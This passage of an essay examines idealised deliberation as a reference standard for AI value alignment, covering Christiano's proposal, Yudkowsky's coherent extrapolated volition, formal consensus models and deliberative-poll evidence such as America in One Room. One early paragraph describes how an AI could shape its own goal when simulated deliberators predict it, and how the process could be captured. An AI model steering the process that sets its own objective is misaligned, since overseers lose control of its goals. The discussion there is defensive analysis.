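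In the formula, Christiano's group is one person, the conditions are unlimited computing power, and the time is as long as the person wants. If H and T contain no randomness, every run has the same result, so one set of values gets a probability of 100%. That certainty could be misleading. A commenter points out that the person must build an environment from scratch, so early decisions about it could affect all the later ones. A scan taken the next morning might produce a slightly different H that reaches entirely different values. To get a useful distribution, an evaluator would have to vary the scan or add chance events, and decide how much of either to allow.

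The definition also leaves the choice of person open, which matters a lot when one person decides for everybody. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls this person a "philosopher-sovereign" and argues that the design of the model hides further value judgments. For example, hunger makes the blog's author less charitable and less able to think clearly, which is a reason to leave it out. But being able to go hungry may also be part of why people care about others who are hungry. Someone deciding whether children should wait longer for protection from malaria might reason worse with a body that can suffer, or might understand the question better.

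Much of the LessWrong discussion is about what could go wrong inside the imagined process. The most obvious danger is isolation. One commenter imagines being kidnapped and put in a box for life to answer a moral question. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. The reply is that a person with unlimited computing power could make the box extremely pleasant and fill it with simulated copies of themselves or other people for company. But they would then have to organise a whole society and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own, which another commenter considers far too hard for one person.

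The strange situation could itself change a person's values. A person who finds an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that they are hypothetical, and might then start to care more about hypothetical people. They might also use the computer to make attractive companions and put off the question forever. Neither outcome would be much evidence of what the person would have concluded with more time to think in ordinary surroundings.

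Someone could also take over the process and use it for their own ends. If human values have a large selfish component, the simulated people might tell the AI to serve them instead of the living. The AI outside could also gain influence without communicating with anyone inside. If the people inside try to predict what the AI will do and adjust their answer accordingly, the AI's dispositions help determine its own goal. One proposed safeguard is to give the process no input and not let it simulate the AI. A similar rule makes sense for the reference distribution, because if the imagined citizens consult the AI scheme that the evaluator is judging, the scheme helps set its own standard.

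### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal, which came eight years before Christiano's, starts from everybody alive instead of one person. He introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on box A, but in another sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's "volition", and he calls the procedure for working it out a "dynamic".

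Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He includes the last condition because people develop by dealing with each other, so the procedure should not predict who you would become alone in a padded cell. He admits that social interaction is probably impossible to predict exactly, but thinks the same is true of a single person.

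He uses several terms to describe how clear the result is:

- *Spread* is the unpredictability in the banana example.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain if you didn't get one, your volition is muddled.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. At a short distance you would readily agree. At a medium distance you would need a lot of education and argument first. At a long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.
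- *Coherence* is strong agreement among many people whose volitions on the matter have little spread or muddle, without strong opposition.

The reference distribution can represent chance variation, which is part of what Yudkowsky means by spread, but it cannot represent muddle. Suppose every run of the mosquito assembly ended in refusal, but the members always regretted refusing and would have regretted a release just as much. The distribution would show 100% for refusal. An evaluator would have to ask the members how they felt about their conclusion to notice the muddle.

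Yudkowsky handles disagreement between people through coherence, which he distinguishes from a majority vote. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. A firm minority of the mosquito country might therefore block a release that most citizens mildly favour. He also wants to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where humanity's future course is still unpredictable, the AI should leave options open, which counts against an irreversible release. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should stop rather than guess. By the end of the essay he had demoted his rules about influence to optional additions, because they might make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the central requirement that the AI act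 only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things.

Yudkowsky does not explain how to compute anyone's volition, how far to extrapolate it, or in what order to apply the conditions. He accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion. Extrapolating further can also increase the spread of conclusions. For example, a hunter-gatherer named Fred who has never heard of AI would need years of education before he could write the program for one, and Yudkowsky expects that chance events would probably lead different versions of Fred to write different programs.

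The distance between citizens' present and final views offers a partial test for drift. If citizens could follow and accept each step from one to the other, the change looks more like learning. If the final view would baffle them, there is less reason to trust it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He would not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, though he might stop anyone from destroying the existing supply. But present approval can't be the whole test, because present views can be wrong, as were those of the many Americans in 1800 who would have been horrified by interracial marriage.

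The proposal could itself be captured by a majority. Yudkowsky considers it possible that only 20% of people would care about fairness, and that the other 80% would vote to exclude that minority. He does not want programmers to rule this out in advance, because doing so would impose their own morality on humanity. Instead, they could appoint a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

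Capture, like a bias against testimony, stays hidden if it happens in every run. If one eloquent landowner always got his way in the mosquito assembly, the evaluator would find no spread in the conclusions and might mistake this for a strong consensus.

Yudkowsky also thinks it would be acceptable for the programmers to try a few other definitions, perhaps three in all, if they dislike the outcome, but that anyone who tries sixteen is looking for the answer they wanted. Someone who computes the reference distribution for many sets of conditions and keeps the most agreeable one makes the same mistake. The simplest protection is to publish q, G, C and t before seeing any results.

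### A deadline or a limit

The choice of t is difficult because any particular length seems arbitrary. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* complains that Christiano's proposal replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation, for which nobody has reliable intuitions. One way out is to drop the deadline and ask where the probabilities end up as time grows:

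P∞(y) = lim P(y | q, G, C, t) as t → ∞

This limit exists if each conclusion's probability eventually gets as close as we like to some fixed value and stays that close. The blog's author thinks it plausible that the simulated person's moral views would stabilise in the long run, though this might depend on the rest of the set-up.

The limit may not exist. Suppose the mosquito assembly keeps replacing its members, and each new intake reacts against the previous one. The probability of a trial is 70% at the end of every odd year and 40% at the end of every even year, forever. The probability is clear at the end of any given year, but it never settles on a long-run value. Averaging the two values would again produce a number that describes no actual assembly.

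Even when the limit exists, individual groups may never settle on a conclusion. For example, if release is excluded, an assembly might have a 20% chance each month of switching between trial and refusal. If 70% of runs favour a trial at first, 62% will do so after one month and about 57% after two, with the share approaching half over time. The distribution settles at 50–50, but every assembly keeps changing its mind, so neither option is a conclusion that an assembly finally reached. By contrast, if every run eventually stopped changing its conclusion, the limit would exist and would give the probabilities of those final conclusions. Whether real deliberators would all reach the same final conclusion is a separate question.

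Some runs might never finish. H can run any program on T, and a program with an endless loop would leave H waiting forever. One safeguard mentioned in the LessWrong discussion is to stop any program that takes more than, say, a million years. But the proposal is supposed to allow computations of any length, and a cut-off would also stop some programs that were about to finish. There is no general method for telling in advance which programs will finish. Runs that never finish have to count as "no conclusion" in the reference distribution, or the probabilities will not add up to one.

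The participants could also decide when they have finished, as Christiano's thinker does. That avoids an arbitrary deadline, but a person deliberating alone may procrastinate, and a stubborn member of a group can hold out until the others give in from exhaustion. It would still be wise to set a final deadline.

A fixed time limit avoids most of these difficulties. The probability of a conclusion after six months exists even if opinion never settles, and evaluators can compare it with the results of real assemblies that sit for six months. They can also check several dates to see whether the distribution is still moving, although one that holds steady from six months to a year could still change in the second year. Sometimes the decision sets the time limit. If the mosquito government must commit its malaria budget in six months, it makes sense to ask what citizens would conclude by then.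 But the budget deadline is not a reason to limit deliberation about what the government owes the neighbouring countries.

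## Would ideal deliberators reach the same conclusion every time?

Nobody can run an ideal deliberation many times to see whether it always ends the same way, but economists, statisticians and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of discussion to work out what that depends on. Even if the members of each assembly come to agree with each other, the reference distribution can still be wide, because two assemblies that start from the same place may agree on different things.

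### Agreement about facts

The best-known result in favour of agreement is a theorem that Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It says that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The economists Cowen and Hanson, in a passage quoted on Econlib, explain that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so disagreement from a well-informed neighbour is itself evidence.

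Aumann's theorem doesn't describe how people reach common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people with common priors can reach it by taking turns stating their current probability for an event and revising it after hearing the other's. If each can distinguish only finitely many possible situations, they end up with the same probability.

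Suppose a swarm of mosquitoes is equally likely to be in any of nine villages, numbered 1 to 9, and Esi and Yaw want to know whether it is in village 3 or 4. Esi can tell whether it is in villages 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Yaw can tell whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows which groups of villages the other can tell apart. The swarm is in village 1.

1. Esi has narrowed it down to villages 1–3, so she says "one third".
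2. Yaw can now rule out villages 7–9, because there Esi would have said "zero". But he already knew it was in 1–4, so he says "one half".
3. Esi learns nothing new from this and repeats "one third".
4. Yaw now changes his mind. If the swarm were in village 4, his last answer would have told Esi so, and she would have been certain. It must be in villages 1–3, so he says "one third" too.

Esi persuaded Yaw just by repeating herself. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that, for any number of steps, there are cases in which two people keep repeating the same conflicting probabilities and agree only at the last step, so an observer who left early would think they were stuck.

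People who agree in this way may still miss something. Suppose a gene comes in two equally common variants, and two scientists want to know whether two mosquito populations have the same one. Each scientist tests a different population and, whatever the result, puts the chance of a match at 50%. They agree at once, although they would know the answer for certain if they compared results. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in their model, because two different bodies of evidence almost never lead to exactly the same probability, so people can infer each other's evidence from the probabilities they state. But real people give rough estimates, such as "about a third", from which others can infer much less.

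These results are encouraging for the reference distribution on factual questions. If every assembly gets the same evidence, shares all of it and starts from the same prior, every run should arrive at the same probability. Assemblies that hear different evidence may each agree internally on a different probability.

An evaluator can meet some of the theorems' requirements by stipulating that ideal deliberators are honest, patient and good at probability. The common prior is harder to justify. Some economists argue from the theorem that people can't all have the same prior, since they plainly do disagree in public.

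The assumption of a common prior is even harder to defend for values. It implies that two people would believe the same thing if they had the same information, but citizens who disagree about how much risk a country may impose on its neighbours might still disagree if they did. An evaluator who assumed that they shared a starting point would remove the differences that make a conclusion this group's own.

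Deliberators who agree on probabilities can still disagree about what to do. Suppose two citizens both conclude that a release has a 10% chance of harming a neighbouring country. One thinks the harm would be 5 times as large as the benefit of the release, and the other thinks 20 times. Multiplied by its probability, the harm is half the benefit for the first citizen and twice the benefit for the second. The first will therefore favour release and the second will oppose it, though neither has made a mistake about the facts.

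### Averaging opinions

People often adjust their opinions towards those of others without working out what evidence those opinions are based on. In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot modelled this as repeated averaging. Each person gives a weight to every member of the group, including themselves, and each person's weights add up to one. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with their own weighted average of the group's opinions. DeGroot was interested in experts' probabilities, but the arithmetic works for any opinion that can be expressed as a number.

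Suppose Esi and Yaw rate their support for releasing the mosquitoes on a scale from 0 to 1. Esi starts at 0.2 and Yaw at 0.8. In run A, Esi gives her own opinion a weight of 0.9 and Yaw's 0.1, while Yaw gives his own 0.7 and Esi's 0.3. In run B, Esi is less sure of herself and gives her own opinion 0.7 and Yaw's 0.3, while Yaw gives his own 0.9 and Esi's 0.1.

| | Esi, run A | Yaw, run A | Esi, run B | Yaw, run B |
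|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After one round | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| After two rounds | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| In the long run | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In both runs, the gap between them shrinks by 40% each round, so they approach agreement. To find where they settle, let v be Esi's share of influence over the final opinion. Her share must stay the same from one round to the next, so in run A, v = 0.9v + 0.3(1 − v), which gives v = 0.75. The final opinion is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. In run B, Esi's share is only 0.25, so the final opinion is 0.65. If they release the mosquitoes whenever their shared support is above one half, they will do so in run B but not in run A.

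The same two people, starting with the same opinions, thus reach two different consensuses. If half of all runs were like A and half like B, the distribution would have peaks at 0.35 and 0.65 and nothing at their average of 0.5.

Trust weights belong in the stated conditions if they reflect who knows more, but they are accidents if they reflect who spoke first or has a pleasant voice. On factual questions, people can earn trust with a record of accurate predictions. It is less clear what would earn someone extra weight on a question like how to treat the neighbours. The evaluator could require equal weights, which would bring Esi and Yaw to 0.5 after one round, but then the evaluator would have chosen the conclusion for them.

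Averaging doesn't always lead to agreement. *On Reaching a Consensus Using Degroot's Iterative Pooling* is mainly about whether experts who keep pooling their probability distributions will converge. *Wisdom of the crowd* illustrates the model with 300 simulated people and notes that when trust is scarce, most still move towards consensus, but those with no chain of trust to the main group keep their own opinions. In the extreme case where Esi and Yaw each adopt the other's opinion completely, they swap opinions forever.

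The people in DeGroot's model never give reasons, so it represents ideal deliberation poorly. Perhaps people who responded only to good arguments would be less easily led to different conclusions.

### When the order of arguments matters

Chung and Duggan (2020), in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, use a model to test the hope that ideal deliberators would reach the same conclusion every time. The model has a list of positions and a list of arguments, and each argument ranks all the positions from best to worst. At any moment, one position is the status quo. A speaker proposes a position and gives an argument for it, and the proposal can replace the status quo only if that argument ranks the proposal higher.

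Their example is a couple choosing a car, but the model fits the mosquito case equally well. Suppose the assembly accepts three arguments. First, release would save the most lives soon. Second, a trial is best for keeping options open, because the country would learn something and could still turn back. It would learn nothing from refusing, and it could not reverse a release. Third, refusal needs no new spending, and a release costs less than a trial with years of monitoring.

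| Rank | Lives saved soon | Keeping options open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Release | Trial | Refusal |
| Middle | Trial | Refusal | Release |
| Worst | Refusal | Release | Trial |

In what Chung and Duggan call myopic discussion, a proposal replaces the status quo whenever the current argument favours it, regardless of what happened before. The assembly could move from refusal to a trial and then to release to save lives. It could then go back to refusal and on to a trial to keep its options open, and then to release and refusal again because each is cheaper than the last. After six sound arguments, it is back where it began and can repeat the circle forever. Chung and Duggan prove that such a discussion can settle only on a position that no argument counts against, and here every position has an argument against it.

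Constructive discussion adds a rule that stops people from cycling through the same positions. Once an argument has justified one position, people can use it again only for a position that ranks even higher on that argument. If the list of positions is finite, every such discussion eventually ends with a position that is best on at least one argument. But Chung and Duggan also prove that it could end with any position that is best on some argument. The three runs below all start from refusal.

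| Order of arguments | What the assembly supports after each | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, options, lives | Refusal, trial, release | Release |
| Cost, lives, options | Refusal, release, trial | Trial |
| Lives, options, cost | Release, trial, refusal | Refusal |

Every assembly hears the same three arguments, and nobody reasons badly or bullies anyone. Yet the argument heard last determines the conclusion each time, because the assembly has already used the other two. If speakers always proposed the position that was best according to their argument, and every order of the arguments were equally likely, the reference distribution would give each conclusion a probability of one third.

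This is a very pure case of path dependence, but it requires that people never weigh one argument against another. In the model, a small cost saving can overturn a proposal that would save thousands of lives. Real citizens would object to that, and an ideal assembly would presumably go back and ask which argument mattered most. The order of the arguments would stop mattering if everyone gave the same answer, but it would still matter if they had no shared way to compare lives with risk.

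Debate, Chung and Duggan's third form of discussion, removes the path dependence. Two people with exactly opposite preferences take turns under the constructive rule, and each plans ahead. Unlike the AI scheme called debate, it has no judge. If the number of arguments is odd, the debaters always reach the same compromise, wherever they start. At least one argument ranks this compromise first, and for each debater, no more than half of the arguments rank first a position that the debater prefers to it.

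Suppose one debater prefers release, then a trial, then refusal, and the other has the reverse preferences, so a trial is the compromise. If the supporter of release began by arguing that it saves lives, she would use up her best argument, and her opponent could then move to a trial and eventually to refusal. So she proposes refusal herself, on grounds of cost. Her opponent sees a similar danger and proposes release, on the grounds that it saves lives. The only argument left is the one about keeping options open, so they end with a trial.

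Chung and Duggan conclude that, of their three forms, conclusions reached through debate have the best claim to democratic legitimacy. This is surprising, since opponents might push each other further apart. The result requires two perfectly strategic debaters, though, and depends on how people count arguments. If someone split "lives saved soon" into the lives of children, pregnant women and everyone else, there would be five arguments, three of which put release first, and the compromise would change from a trial to release. An evaluator who adopted this form of debate would get a narrow distribution but have to justify the list of arguments.

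### Agreeing on what the choice is about

Discussion might also make a group's decision more stable without changing anyone's favourite option. In *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, Dryzek and List (2003) argue for reconciling deliberative democracy with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, whose results seem to show that collective decisions can be unstable or meaningless. In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, List (2002) distinguishes substantive agreement, on which option is best, from meta-level agreement, which can be agreement on what the choice is about.

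Suppose the mosquito assembly divides into three equal groups, whose rankings match the three columns of the table of arguments. Two thirds prefer release to a trial, two thirds prefer a trial to refusal, and two thirds prefer refusal to release. Whatever the assembly chooses, a majority would prefer another option, so if it holds a series of votes, the result depends on the order of the votes.

Now suppose discussion leads everyone to see the choice as one about how far to go, with refusal at one end, release at the other and a trial in between. The group that likes refusal best used to rank the trial last because of its cost, but now ranks release last. Nobody's first choice has changed, but everyone's preferences are now single-peaked, which means that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite along the line. A trial now beats each alternative by two to one,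 whatever the order of voting.

There is some evidence that deliberation does this. In *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues found that people's preferences were closer to single-peaked after deliberative polls than before. The working-paper version reports larger effects on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about the options themselves did not generally increase.

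But different runs can still produce different stable majorities. Imagine a second assembly that comes to see the choice mainly as one about money, with refusal the cheapest option, the trial the most expensive and release in between. The group that wants a trial would then put release second, and release would beat both alternatives. Both assemblies have the same first choices and reach a clear decision, but their decisions differ only because someone in the first made "how far should we go?" seem the natural question.

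Even people who agree on how to order the options along a line may not have single-peaked preferences. It seems reasonable for a citizen to accept that a trial lies between refusal and release but still think it the worst of the three, because it costs money, it saves few lives and the country may learn little from it.

### Would people's values converge?

These models keep people's basic values, or the list of arguments they accept, fixed. With much longer reflection, people might revise those too, and perhaps they would all end up with the same ones. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. A reference distribution can be narrow even if people are neither correct nor motivated,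 so only the paper's arguments about agreement itself are relevant to how narrow it would be.

They think the agreement we see today is weak evidence. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost anything. People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church had a revelation against polygamy while the US government was pressing the Church to end it. And people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

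A footnote in *Convergence and Compromise* models this as each person's view changing at random, independently of the others. The expected distance between two views in the model grows with the square root of time, so assemblies that sat for six months would end up about twice as far apart as assemblies that sat for six weeks.

The assumption of independence fits separate runs much better than it fits members of one assembly, because members argue with each other and people in separate runs cannot. The assumption that views follow a random walk is more doubtful. If good arguments keep pulling people back towards the same view, the distance between runs will stop growing, however long they continue.

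Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs if there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, though people might not want to act on those beliefs. If there are no such facts, they see little reason to expect agreement, because ethics has too many "free parameters". Two people might both come to believe that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant. The process of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give to intuitions versus simplicity, and how far to move from where one started. They cite Joe Carlsmith, who has written about the limits of idealising reflection.

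One reply is that much moral disagreement rests on factual mistakes or errors in reasoning, which better deliberation would correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this seriously but expect differences to remain after people have corrected all their mistakes. Another reply is that everyone is drawn to some experiences and avoids others, which gives even people who deny moral facts something to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that many people value experiences they would otherwise avoid, such as sad films and hard exercise.

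The strongest reply, at least for a reference distribution, is that most decisions need much less agreement than Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind. They ask whether people would agree on the best possible future, and they think only a narrow range of futures comes close to it, so even small differences in values could lose most of what is at stake. The mosquito government has only three options, and two citizens could disagree about every free parameter in ethics and still both choose a trial. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves imagine people with rival values listing their priorities, and they expect the lists to match at the top, on items including easily curable diseases and extreme poverty, before eventually diverging.

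So their argument gives good reason to expect a wide distribution of conclusions on questions about the ultimate shape of civilisation, but much less reason to expect one on an ordinary public decision, unless that decision depends on a point where people's values differ.

### Narrow and wide distributions

Only experiments can show how much real groups vary. Going by these models, a narrow distribution of conclusions is most likely where shared evidence can settle the question, or where one option comes out best on nearly every argument that people accept. For example, if four of the five arguments in a constructive discussion favoured a trial, and each was equally likely to come last, 80% of runs would end in a trial.

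The distribution of conclusions is more likely to have several peaks when strong arguments favour different options, people have no shared way to weigh them, and the group is under pressure to agree. Each run then reaches a firm conclusion, but chance differences in trust, order or framing determine which one. A question with a finely graded answer, such as how much compensation to offer a neighbouring country, may instead produce a broad spread without distinct peaks, because small differences in values lead to small differences in the amount.

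Disagreement about values does not always widen the distribution. Of the two citizens discussed earlier, one thinks harm to the neighbours would be 5 times as bad as the release would be good, and the other thinks it would be 20 times as bad. Both favour release if the chance of harm is below 5%, and both oppose it if the chance is above 20%, so they disagree only when it is in between. The distribution for the mosquito question could be wide while the best estimate of the chance of harm is 10%, and become narrow if further research moved the estimate to 1%, without anyone's values changing.

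## What do real human deliberations show about the standard?

Nobody can observe people deliberating under ideal conditions, so evaluators need to use real deliberations with measurable results as a substitute. The best substitute would have excellent conditions and many repeated runs, but the main studies have only one or the other. Deliberative polls give people balanced information and time to talk, but usually put a question to a single gathering. The experiments that repeat a task many times give people much less help.

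### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll at Stanford in the 1980s. Hewitt and colleagues, who use such polls to test chatbots, report that the university's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150. Their purpose is to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

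1. A committee whose members hold different views checks a briefing for accuracy and balance. It gives arguments for and against each proposal.
2. The organisers survey a random sample of the public before anyone sees the briefing.
3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator. The organisers assign people to groups at random.
4. Each group agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with each other, and everyone hears the answers.
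5. The participants fill in the same questionnaire again, in confidence.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

Participants in a deliberative poll never vote by show of hands or try to reach a joint decision, because the organisers want each person's own judgment, free of pressure to go along with the others. An evaluator who wants the probability of each conclusion therefore has to add a rule, such as a majority vote, for turning hundreds of individual opinions into one conclusion. Researchers usually don't do this and instead report the net opinion shift, which is the change in the group's average opinion on a proposal.

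Any part of a deliberative poll's weekend might change people's minds. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these parts with an experiment inside a poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the participants discussed airport expansion first and half discussed revenue sharing between towns first, so midway through the weekend each half had discussed an issue the other had not. Discussion had a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, than on views about the airport, a familiar local controversy.

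Fishkin and his co-authors cite this experiment and one other as evidence that people who only receive information barely change their opinions. If so, giving citizens a leaflet on gene drives and surveying them a week later would be a poor substitute for deliberation. The New Haven result also suggests that an assembly on gene drives would change more minds while the topic is new to most people than after ten years of national argument.

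### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three stayed to the end. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants and a control group of 844 people. Before and after the weekend, the participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

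Fishkin and colleagues concentrate on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. To qualify, a proposal had to get the most extreme rating from at least 15% of each party, at opposite ends of the scale, and the majority of each party had to lean the same way as its extreme members. Opinion on some of these proposals changed a great deal:

- Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%.
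- Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%.
- Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23% to 62%. Democratic support rose too, from 66% to 88%.
- Democratic support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%.
- Democratic support for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 82% to 59%.

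The two parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group barely changed. The researchers count a significant effect compared with the control group on 20 proposals, including the trade agreement, which both parties ended up favouring. One exception was the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, on which the gap between the parties widened slightly.

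On all 26 proposals, the people who started at 0 or 10 also moved towards the other side. Some of this is automatic, since a person who starts at 10 can only stay there or go down. But the control group's most extreme members had just as much room to move, and the gap narrowed significantly more among participants on every proposal.

Fishkin and colleagues' explanation is that the participants had formed their opinions from one-sided arguments and were now taking the other side's arguments seriously, perhaps for the first time. But the participants had also come to like each other. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 people all weekend. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14. Warmth may help people listen, which would make it part of good deliberation. It may also lead someone to soften an opinion for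 the sake of a new friend, even on a confidential questionnaire.

### What was left after ten months

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again. They combined each person's ratings of the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' average scores.

| Issue area | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
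|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on everything else. Ten months later, less than a third of the shift on immigration remained, and health care was the only area where most of the shift lasted. When the participants are compared with the control group, the lasting effects on policy opinions seem to disappear. The warmer feelings between the parties also faded.

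The researchers think this fading does not matter if the purpose is to consult the public, because what counts is what people think when the arguments are fresh. That is fair, since we don't doubt a jury's verdict just because the jurors have forgotten the evidence a year later. But opinions would also have faded if people had changed their minds mainly because of the company and the atmosphere in Dallas. Researchers could test for this by showing the participants the arguments again at home and seeing whether they returned to the opinions they held at the end of the weekend.

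The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on how people voted. Just before the 2020 election, 59.5% of the participants who answered the survey intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their opinions worth listening to, and ten months after the weekend knew more about politics in general.

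However, the participants started out about a third of a point more liberal than the control group on the 10-point scale, and were less likely to be white or to own their homes. To allow for such differences, the researchers built a statistical model of how people would vote based on the control group's initial characteristics, then applied it to the participants. It predicted most of their votes well, but participants with moderately liberal scores, especially between 4 and 5, chose Biden more often than it predicted. So the initial differences probably don't explain the whole gap, though the model could only adjust for what the survey had measured.

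### How close was the weekend to the ideal?

America in One Room meets several conditions that philosophers have asked for. Participants heard both sides from a vetted briefing and from experts, and they talked with people who disagreed with them. More than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator sometimes tried to influence the group.

It was much further from the ideal in the time it allowed. If each of the five issues had one 90-minute small-group discussion and one 90-minute session with experts, participants had 15 hours for 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes per proposal. That may be enough time to hear the main argument on each side and ask a question, but it is hardly enough to reconsider one's principles, as reflective equilibrium requires.

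The choice of members raises the same problem as the mosquito country's neighbours. Only registered voters took part, so undocumented immigrants had no part in discussing what should happen to them. Many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances, but the immigrants could not speak for themselves.

The questionnaire also fixed the options, most of which presidential candidates or other policymakers were already discussing. If a mosquito poll let participants choose only between releasing the mosquitoes and refusing to, those who thought of a trial could argue for it all weekend but not record their support for it at the end.

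### Would another weekend have ended the same way?

A poll with more than 500 participants gives a good estimate of what the public would think after the same weekend, but much less information about how another weekend might have gone.

Suppose 523 citizens of the mosquito country take part in a poll, and 65% end up preferring a trial to any other option. A different random sample would usually give a figure within about 4 percentage points of that, so it would almost certainly show a majority for the trial too. But everyone at the weekend hears the same experts, so one brilliant or terrible answer may shift hundreds of opinions in the same direction. If accidents of this kind shift support with a standard deviation of 10 points, about one weekend in 14 would end without a majority for the trial. We can't tell from one poll whether the standard deviation is 10 points or 1, because all the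 participants experienced the same accidents.

The small groups in America in One Room give a little evidence of how much results vary between discussions. About 40 groups separately discussed the same briefing, but they were not independent runs because they shared the sessions with experts. They also had different members. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 3 points, the averages of random groups of 13 will typically differ from it by 0.8 points before anyone has spoken. Only variation beyond that could come from the discussions.

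In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues looked for signs that small groups distort their members' opinions. They tested for three effects in 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. Homogenisation means the members' opinions become more alike. Polarisation means the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. Domination means it moves towards the views that socially advantaged members held at the start. They found no strong or regular tendency towards any of these. There was slight homogenisation, and groups moved slightly towards the middle of the scale.

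This is good news for anyone who shares Lynn Sanders's worry that men and people of higher status will dominate a discussion. The discussions took place under better conditions than those in any of the studies below. But large effects in opposite directions can produce an average near zero. If one forceful speaker moved a group towards release and another moved a different group towards refusal, neither effect would appear in the average unless such speakers tended to be advantaged people. Group members also never had to agree. Members of an assembly that must produce one answer could develop more similar views, and two such assemblies could end up further apart.

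### Juries with the same case

An experiment with mock juries is the nearest thing to running one deliberation many times. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) asked more than 3,000 people, in over 500 juries, to decide how much a defendant should pay as punishment for causing an injury. Many juries considered the same case, so the researchers could see how much their awards varied.

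In the experiment, deliberation made jury awards more unpredictable. If each jury had simply averaged the figures of six people drawn at random, awards would have varied only about 40% as much as individuals' figures do.

Deliberation also tended to raise a jury's award above the median of the figures its members had written down before deliberating. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When people rated the appropriate severity of punishment on a scale instead of naming a sum of money, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

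An evaluator would notice the erratic awards by comparing juries. The upward shift is harder to notice because it affects juries in general, and the evaluator would have to know what the jurors thought before deliberating. Even then, the shift would not obviously be a mistake. People may name low figures until someone reminds them how rich the defendant is, and that reminder may be a good reason for a higher award.

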